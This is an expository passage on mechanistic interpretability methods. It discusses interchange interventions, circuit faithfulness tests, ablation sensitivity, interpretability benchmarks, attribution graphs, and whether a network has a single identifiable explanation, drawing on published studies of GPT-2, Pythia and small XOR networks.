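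Researchers usually take the new activation from a run on another input, as in patching. They can then run the algorithm on that same input to find what the new activation should represent. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention when they compare its result with the algorithm's prediction.

### One swap by hand

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, a + b + c. The hypothesis is that the network computes s = a + b, stores s at a location L, and then adds c.

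On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), it computes s = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but set s to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. In the matching experiment, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at L with those from its run on (4, 5, 6). If the network also outputs 12, it passes this test.

One success is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping in the sum of any two of them adds 6 to the output. A less regular second input separates the possibilities:

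| What L holds | Output with L from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L from (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| b alone | 9 | 11 |
| c alone | 9 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the outputs to match for every pair of inputs. Three digits make 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to test them all. If the outputs match for every pair, and the location that holds c passes the corresponding test, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A probe could not establish this, because it may detect information in L that the network never uses.

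Nobody can run every pair of English sentences, and real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly. Mechanistic work on large language models therefore aims at approximate causal abstraction, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes. The usual measure is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. For a set D of input pairs (x, x′), it is

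IIA = (number of pairs for which N(x | do(L := L(x′))) = A(x | do(s := s(x′)))) / |D|

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses this measure to argue that a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, by ordinary base-10 addition.

A score should be compared with what a location that has no effect would score. In the adding task, two random inputs have the same a + b about 6.7 per cent of the time. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs, so a location that the network ignores still scores about 6.7 per cent. If the variable has only two equally common values, such as whether the repeated name came first or second, such a location scores 50 per cent. An accuracy of 60 per cent would therefore be respectable in the adding task but poor for a variable with two values.

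Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model. They trained it to judge how two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", are logically related, and it was right 88 per cent of the time on a hard test set. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that works up from matching words to matching phrases. An older kind of network, which scored 46 per cent, showed no sign of following that algorithm.

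### When an algorithm fits only partly

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the adding experiment on GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They expected a sum to be spread across several neurons, so they used distributed alignment search, which learns a group of directions in a layer's activations. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the directions so that swapping activations along them produces the outputs the algorithm predicts.

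Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be swapped separately, so the model had not yet added anything. At layer 11, only the complete sum could be swapped. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second. But even that sum didn't fit fully, so Pîslar and colleagues infer that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs. They propose combining several algorithms, with the input determining which one applies. An imperfect search could also have produced the partial fit.

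One hypothesis, that the chosen directions hold all the information needed for the total, scored perfectly at every layer. In an early layer this is true because 256 directions are enough to hold all three numbers, whether or not the model has added them. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model. It has no intermediate steps to get wrong, so a high score is better evidence for an algorithm that makes more detailed predictions. Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a hypothesis by how many inputs it explains with some internal structure, and they found that stronger hypotheses were less accurate.

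In the search, the experimenter also fits the mapping to the data. Scoring the mapping on new pairs guards against memorised swaps, but incompatible algorithms can still score perfectly if the mapping is flexible enough.

### The Mary and John circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that is the best-known attempt at a complete mechanism in a language model. The circuit completes sentences in which one name appears twice and the right answer is the name that appears once. The researchers generated these sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. They proposed that the model identifies all the names in the sentence, removes those that occur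 twice, and outputs the one that is left.

Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record where it was |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
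| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", find the word after the first "John", and so also detect the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Take that record to the end of the sentence and steer the copying heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it into the answer |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to the same name but lower its logit |
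| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, so the change doesn't affect heads outside those routes. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names, none of them repeated. They identified the name movers by patching the direct route from each head to the logits. They then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the routes into the name movers, and the heads that detect the repetition by patching the routes into the S-inhibition heads.

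The researchers then tested the roles they had proposed for the attention heads. The name movers gave "Mary" 59 per cent of their attention on average. To see whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

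The S-inhibition heads turned out to work somewhat differently from the three-step algorithm. Wang and colleagues distinguished two signals that these heads might send, "avoid the name John" and "avoid the place where the first John stood", and patched in activations that reversed one or both:

| | Position signal intact | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name signal intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
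| Name signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the name signal halves the margin between "Mary" and "John", but "Mary" still scores higher. Reversing only the position signal makes "John" score higher. "Remove the repeated name" is therefore a fair summary of the result, but the model does this mainly by marking a position in the sentence.

The researchers also used their understanding of the circuit to find a way to make the model err. They put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model then wrongly rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on the usual sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and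 colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Finding 26 heads with plausible roles doesn't show that they make up the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for this, and many later researchers have adopted or adapted them. Let F be the average margin, M the full model, and C the circuit, which is run with all other heads ablated.

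Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit's margin was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 per cent.

A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. If a network has two separate pathways and either is enough for the answer, a circuit that contains only one of them will be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when one removes the same heads from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the difference

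|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the whole of the one pathway in the circuit, nothing is left of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly by the other pathway, and the large difference exposes the omission.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. The differences were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost all of the original margin. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Something outside the circuit evidently helps with the task, or reacts to damage in ways the circuit doesn't reproduce.

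Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the margin, at least after some other set of heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but removing the least important one changed the margin by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A circuit can be faithful to the model and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the less distinct ones. Its margin was only 0.1 away from the model's, closer than the full circuit's, even though it lacked heads that they had good evidence the model uses. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but in the search for the worst sets, both circuits did about equally badly.

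### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

To run a circuit alone, researchers have to ablate the rest of the network, which means replacing its activations with other values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices this involves, including which replacement values to use, whether to ablate whole attention heads or only the connections between them, and whether to ablate at every word. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

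Varying these choices for the Mary and John circuit changed the score of 87 per cent a great deal, and some combinations gave scores above 100 or below 0. Ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating heads. Scores were lower when replacement values came from single sentences rather than an average over many, and ablating at every word also lowered them. The version that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific connections at specific words, had a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit typically favoured the right name by more than the full model did.

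The score even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The average margins are equal, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

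The example also shows how an average can hide errors that cancel out. With Wang and colleagues' type of ablation, the middle half of the scores for individual sentences could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The percentage becomes enormous when the model's own margin is near zero, so the outliers probably mean little. The wide middle range is more worrying, because a circuit that was the model's mechanism should reproduce the model's margin on each sentence.

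Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select between names. Replacing them with zeros means the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a circuit that accounts for one may not account for the other.

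A faithfulness score depends on choices about ablation, which makes it less general but not arbitrary. The claim being tested settles some of these choices. For example, a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections. For the other choices, researchers can state the ablation as part of the claim, as in "given that a name comes next, these heads choose which one". A score of 87 per cent supports that claim better than it supports the broader claim that "these heads complete the sentence".

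### Six circuits under stricter tests

None of this gives a threshold for a good score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the properties a circuit should ideally have into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two had been deliberately built into their networks. The other four came from trained transformers and performed the Mary and John task, choosing a later year in sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", continuing a repeated sequence (induction), and completing the documentation of a computer program.

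The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the full model and how often it does worse. The two should be about equally common. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model still varies with the full model's performance from input to input. It shouldn't if the circuit contained everything relevant. The minimality test adds random connections to the circuit and measures how much changes when one of them is removed. An original connection is unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than removing a random one.

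| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Program documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

Some of the failures are more serious than others. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit whose margin was 0.01 too low on every sentence would fail, though few people would reject it for that. Failing the independence test is more serious because it means that the rest of the network still has information about the task, which fits Wang and colleagues' own finding that their circuit was incomplete. On minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the Mary and John circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.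 This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result that all 26 heads matter, since a head can be necessary even if some of its connections aren't.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no difference, so it may pass only because there are too few data to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences.

They also compared the circuits with random ones, and the Mary and John circuit was more faithful than random circuits about 90 per cent as large as the whole model. This test is easy to pass, because a random circuit does well only if it happens to include the essential connections. If 50 connections are essential and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it will have all of them only about once in 200 tries. Beating random circuits therefore shows that the researchers found something real, but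 not that they found the mechanism.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

The two circuits that passed every test came from Tracr, a program that translates an algorithm into the weights of a small transformer. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. Because the algorithm is known in advance, a test that rejected the correct circuit would be faulty. But there are only two of these circuits, and even if they were a random sample, passing two out of two would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a test that accepts only 22 per cent of correct circuits. One would also have to check that the test rejects wrong circuits.

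Even in such a network, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a connection in the x-counting network that carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the network. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against an answer key based on zeros, although the methods themselves used values from other inputs, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a key based on the same ablation as the methods, and had all three methods consider individual connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

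Tracr's networks weren't trained, and their weights are tidier than those of ordinary networks. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to match a chosen algorithm under interchange interventions. The training also penalises any influence on the output from parts that the algorithm doesn't use. As a result, the weights look more natural than Tracr's, and the algorithm is still known.

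MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, followed in 2025 and compares methods mainly on ordinary language models. Half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the network's components or connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of increasing size, so a method does well if even small circuits reproduce the model's behavior. The other half tests how well methods locate the activations that hold a given variable in an algorithm, measured by interchange-intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best on this half, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

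MIB has no known correct circuits for its ordinary models. It can rank methods by how well their circuits reproduce the model's behavior under one kind of ablation, but a circuit could score well on that test and still be incomplete. One of its models comes from InterpBench and has a known circuit, so the benchmark can check directly whether a method found the right connections.

Failing on a network whose mechanism is known is strong evidence against a method, since the method ought to work on the simplest cases. Success is weaker evidence that it will work on ordinary models, because InterpBench's training discourages the features that made the Mary and John circuit hard to complete, such as backup heads and several routes to one answer. A better test would deliberately build in those features and check which methods still find the whole mechanism.

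### Attribution graphs

A team spent a long time tracing heads by hand for one kind of sentence in a small model. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that draws a diagram, called an attribution graph, of a model's computation for a single prompt. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which people were using at the time. Barez and colleagues compare such work to attempts in the 1990s to extract simple state machines from recurrent networks.

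The first step is to train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model whose features are easier to label than neurons.

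The replacement model makes errors, so for the prompt being studied, the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer. They also fix the attention patterns, and the divisors that rescale activations, at their values from the original run. With these held constant, each feature's influence on a later one is just its activation times a fixed weight. The input to a feature t is then a sum over everything upstream of it:

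input to t = constant + Σ (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The graph starts from features, words and the added-back errors, and ends at the possible next words. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune the weakest parts and group similar features.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas and from there to "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The first path suggests that the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

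The graph always reproduces the model's answer to its own prompt, because the added errors and fixed attention patterns guarantee it. This agreement would occur whether or not the features corresponded to steps the model takes, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Evidence has to come from interventions on the original model. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features there and inserted California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Such a specific result would be surprising if the features had nothing to do with the state. But as in other steering experiments, the intervention may have activated pathways that are normally dormant, and some of the interventions had to be stronger than the features' natural activity to have much effect. Checking that the intermediate features also change as the graph predicts is a more demanding test than checking the answer alone.

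The graphs show what the added errors affect but don't explain where they come from. Fixing the attention patterns also means a graph can show what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the Mary and John task, that would omit most of the mechanism, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. Each graph also covers only one prompt. The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

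Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method to attention. A head's attention from one word to another depends on a product of the activations at the two words, so they could split that product into contributions from pairs of features, one at each word. This begins to explain why heads attend where they do. Open-source tools released the same year let other researchers draw graphs for smaller public models and repeat the interventions.

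### Relevance, role, organisation and stability

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from an experimental result to a mechanism. Two concern relevance and role. The other three concern how the roles depend on one another, what stays the same across conditions, and whether the researchers chose the right kind of part.

The choice of which kind of component to study can itself be seen as a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads and left every MLP in place. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing them all made the model unable to do the task. An explanation that covers only the heads is therefore incomplete, and its faithfulness score doesn't reflect this because the MLPs were running during the test.

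Faithfulness is mainly evidence of relevance. It shows that a group of parts is enough to produce the answer under a given ablation, but not what each part does. The copying test on the name movers is evidence about their role. To test organisation, Hu and colleagues recommend comparing several interventions whose results would differ depending on how the parts are arranged. They give an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended. This suggests that either side can keep the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown by itself.

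Wang and colleagues had comparable evidence for one link in their circuit. If the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on, changing that signal at the earlier heads should do as much damage as changing it at the S-inhibition heads. It did at least 88 per cent as much, while patching in different names at the same positions did less than 8 per cent as much. Interchange interventions test organisation more systematically, because the algorithm predicts a particular output for each swap.

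Stability is the step with the least evidence. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training, or in larger models, while the heads that carried it out changed. In such cases, the claim "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it" may be justified for a whole family of models, while the claim "head 9 in layer 9 copies the name" may be justified only for one of them. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary study of the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. They again found a small set of heads acting directly on the answer, but some of those heads attended to neither name.

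## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

A circuit could pass every test that the Mary and John circuit failed and still not be the network's mechanism, because a different circuit might pass them too. Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. The transmission rate in D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic model, for example, was not identifiable from early data. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term, and call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence they accept, not counting versions that differ only in their labels, such as one that swaps 0 and 1 throughout.

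### Two algorithms for one function

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Algorithm 1 checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Algorithm 2 checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

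| Inputs | Algorithm 1: at least one | Algorithm 1: not both | Algorithm 2: only the first | Algorithm 2: only the second | Output of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These four rows cover every possible input, so no behavioural test can distinguish the algorithms. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 for any behavioural evidence.

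An intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. We run each one on (1, 1), but give its first step the value that step has on (1, 0). In Algorithm 1, "at least one" was already 1, so the output stays 0. In Algorithm 2, "only the first" changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output. To try this on a network, though, we have to know which activations hold the first step, and more than one answer may fit the network. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron fits "at least one" perfectly if we count activations above 0.3 as 1, and it fits "both" just as well if we set the threshold at 0.7.

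### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common such ambiguities are by training networks small enough that the candidate explanations could be listed. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched this network in two ways. Starting from the network, they tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed, layer by layer, the ways to divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron acted as a logic gate on the neurons feeding it. They found 85 perfect circuits and an average of 535.8 ways to read each one as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

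Researchers started with two candidate algorithms for XOR, tried assigning the steps of each to every group of neurons, and kept the assignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had such assignments, 159 in total, even after the researchers discarded any that was just a narrower version of another.

The totals overstate some of this variety. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all the algorithms that passed, four in total with twelve mappings. Swapping 0 and 1 in some of the steps turns two of the algorithms into the other two, which leaves two algorithms and six mappings. One is Algorithm 1, where either of two neurons can compute "at least one". The other computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is 1, which is redundant.

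The number of circuit readings is much larger partly also because a reading only had to fit the activations that occur on ordinary inputs. Méloux and colleagues list the 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the last step, which computes the output from two neurons, x and y, in the last hidden layer. In one reading, the network outputs 1 whenever x is 0. In the other, it outputs 1 only when x is 0 and y is 1. The two readings give different outputs when x and y are both 0, but none of the four inputs produces that combination. Inserting the value of y from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would produce it, and the result would count against at least one of the readings.

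Most networks still have several explanations after allowing for this. Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. From the smallest size to the largest, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation, which could make them too high. The circuit counts, however, are too low, because the researchers could examine only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

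Fewer explanations fit networks trained to compute several functions at once, perhaps because these networks had less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, but did not change significantly beyond that.

### Evidence from larger networks

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so there are no comparable counts for models that people use. Méloux and colleagues studied a larger network than the XOR ones, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Its input has 784 pixels and its first two layers have 128 neurons each, but they made the last layers only three neurons wide so that they could search them exhaustively. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in these last layers. Each still works when attached to the full earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. But these circuits differ only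 in the last layers, which are as narrow as those of the XOR networks, so we can infer little about wide layers from this result.

There are only scattered examples for language models. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each flip the answer to the same riddle, and Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit for the Mary and John task came closer to the model's margin than their full circuit did. These cases show that more than one circuit can fit the same faithfulness score, but not that a language model has thousands of equally good explanations. Larger networks contain more candidates, but a language model also has to do many tasks with the same parts, which seemed to reduce the number of explanations in the small networks. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

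It is also unclear what the parts of a language model are. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features could replace similar ones already there. Adding others improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations, so it had been missing something. Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and it often split a feature into more general ones. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

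The training objective explains part of this. It rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so if the dictionary has room, giving Einstein his own feature lets the autoencoder use one feature instead of three whenever a text mentions him. An explanation that uses the Einstein feature conflicts with one that uses the three general features only if somebody claims that one dictionary lists the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for such units by other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

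### Too little evidence or too many pathways

Several explanations can fit the same evidence for two reasons, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls underspecification and overdetermination. An explanation is underspecified when the observations are too few, or the admissible explanations too flexible, to single one out. One example is the neuron that computes either "at least one" or "both", depending on where one sets the threshold. Overdetermination occurs when the network itself has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour.

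To resolve underspecification, researchers need to narrow the class of explanations they allow, for example by limiting how complex a probe may be. This doesn't help with overdetermination, because ruling out an explanation doesn't remove the pathway it describes. Overdetermination requires further tests of the network, usually with more specific interventions.

The paper has a small example with two internal parts, A and B. Both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. There are four possible circuits, since each part can be in or out, and the parts left out are set to 0. A circuit predicts the result of an intervention on a part it contains, but treats an intervention on any other part as having no effect. If X is 0 and 1 equally often, the circuits make these average errors:

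| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all predict the network's output perfectly. Setting A to 1 makes the real network output 1 even when X is 0, which the circuit with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both.

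Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on what one asks as well as on the network. *Dead Salmons* defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

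The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from symmetries we agree to ignore. The questions may be about ablations, swaps or outputs on ordinary inputs. If they are about swaps, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

If at least one explanation in E answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but not increase it. Restricting E can also reduce that number, but restricting it to a few favourites assumes part of the conclusion. *Dead Salmons* therefore asks researchers to state all three choices.

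### Mappings that can do anything

The choice of E includes how flexible the mapping may be. Méloux and colleagues assigned each step of an algorithm to a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search allows more mappings, because it in effect rotates a layer's activation space before choosing the parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function.

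This function, φ, recodes a layer's activations h as a new list of numbers, φ(h), in which each variable of the algorithm has its own entries. To swap a variable, the experimenter replaces its entries with those from another run, uses the inverse φ⁻¹ to turn the list back into activations, and runs the rest of the network from there.

Sutter and colleagues proved that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some φ makes every such swap come out as the algorithm predicts. Roughly, this is possible because the list after a swap combines entries from two runs, and usually no ordinary input would produce that combination. The network's normal behaviour therefore doesn't constrain which activations φ⁻¹ should return for it, so φ⁻¹ can return activations that make the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

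The proof assumes that every layer still distinguishes all the inputs and that, for every possible output, some activations at that layer lead to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. The inputs must be countable, meaning that one could in principle number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with pieces of text. Sutter and colleagues think these conditions hold approximately for most networks of interest.

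The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover networks with random weights, and the evidence about those comes from experiments. Sutter and colleagues used a version of the Mary and John task in which the algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is mentioned first or second. For φ they trained a reversible neural network of up to eight layers, which they applied to models with 31 to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family of public language models.

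With this flexible mapping, models of every size with random weights had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. The algorithm also aligned, though less closely, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In the largest model, interchange-intervention accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to get the answers right after about 3,000 steps. When the mapping was limited to rotations and reflections, this accuracy came close to perfect only once training was complete.

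A random network hasn't learned to identify who receives the drink, so the algorithm must have come from the mapping φ. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the old difficulty with flexible probes, which can compute a property themselves. Intervening on the network doesn't remove the difficulty, because φ determines what the intervention is.

The successful mappings worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used names that had not occurred in training. Sutter and colleagues also tried a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists but not that it can be found, and for one algorithm for this task, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of mapping. They attribute this to a φ that was too small.

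### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers made a similar argument long before anyone aligned algorithms with language models. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to a rule. For example, one such machine alternates between states A and B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, over four seconds. If "A" means r₁ or r₃, and "B" means r₂ or r₄, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992 about a wall and a word-processing program.

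If that is right, saying that a brain or a network computes something tells us almost nothing about it. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's translation fits only what the rock happened to do. A machine's rule also covers what the machine would do in other states and with other inputs, and nothing in the translation ensures that the rock would do the same. Chalmers also required that the machine's state have several components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that those parts affect one another as the rule specifies. A rock has no parts that meet these requirements for an interesting program.

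Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement precise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that Sutter and colleagues have in effect found a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Their mappings hold under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. The weak point is now what counts as a part, because the entries of φ(h) are separate from one another but each may depend on every neuron in the layer.

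Requiring the parts to be separate groups of neurons would rule out too much. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. This algorithm did not fit the network under any assignment of neurons to steps, but it did fit after a rotation of the activations. Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so a useful account has to permit some recoding.

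They also construct a case in which recoding seems to go too far. A circuit has two internal parts, P and Q. P is true when the first pair matches. Q computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, and the output copies Q. This looks different from the obvious algorithm, since nothing in the circuit compares the second pair separately. Yet P and Q have the same value exactly when the second pair matches, so if we let "P equals Q" stand for that comparison, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. This reading requires a strange kind of intervention. To make the circuit behave as if the first pair didn't match, one has to set P to false and also give Q a new rule that depends only on the second pair.

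Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm, because the recoding specifies exactly how to control it. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to hold for untested inputs, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to do that. On this view, the mappings that failed on unfamiliar names show only that Sutter and colleagues could control a random network on familiar ones.

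### Can simplicity decide?

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by asking which is simpler, covers more cases or agrees better with other theories. Philosophers call these qualities explanatory virtues. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out a framework of these virtues for mechanistic interpretability.

If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, Bayes' rule implies that the evidence doesn't change their relative odds. Simplicity can therefore justify believing one of them only if there is some reason to expect neural networks to use simple mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues mention evidence that networks tend to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, and that in some cases a general algorithm gradually replaces memorised answers during training. This supports preferring simple explanations, but it doesn't show that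 the simplest is always right.

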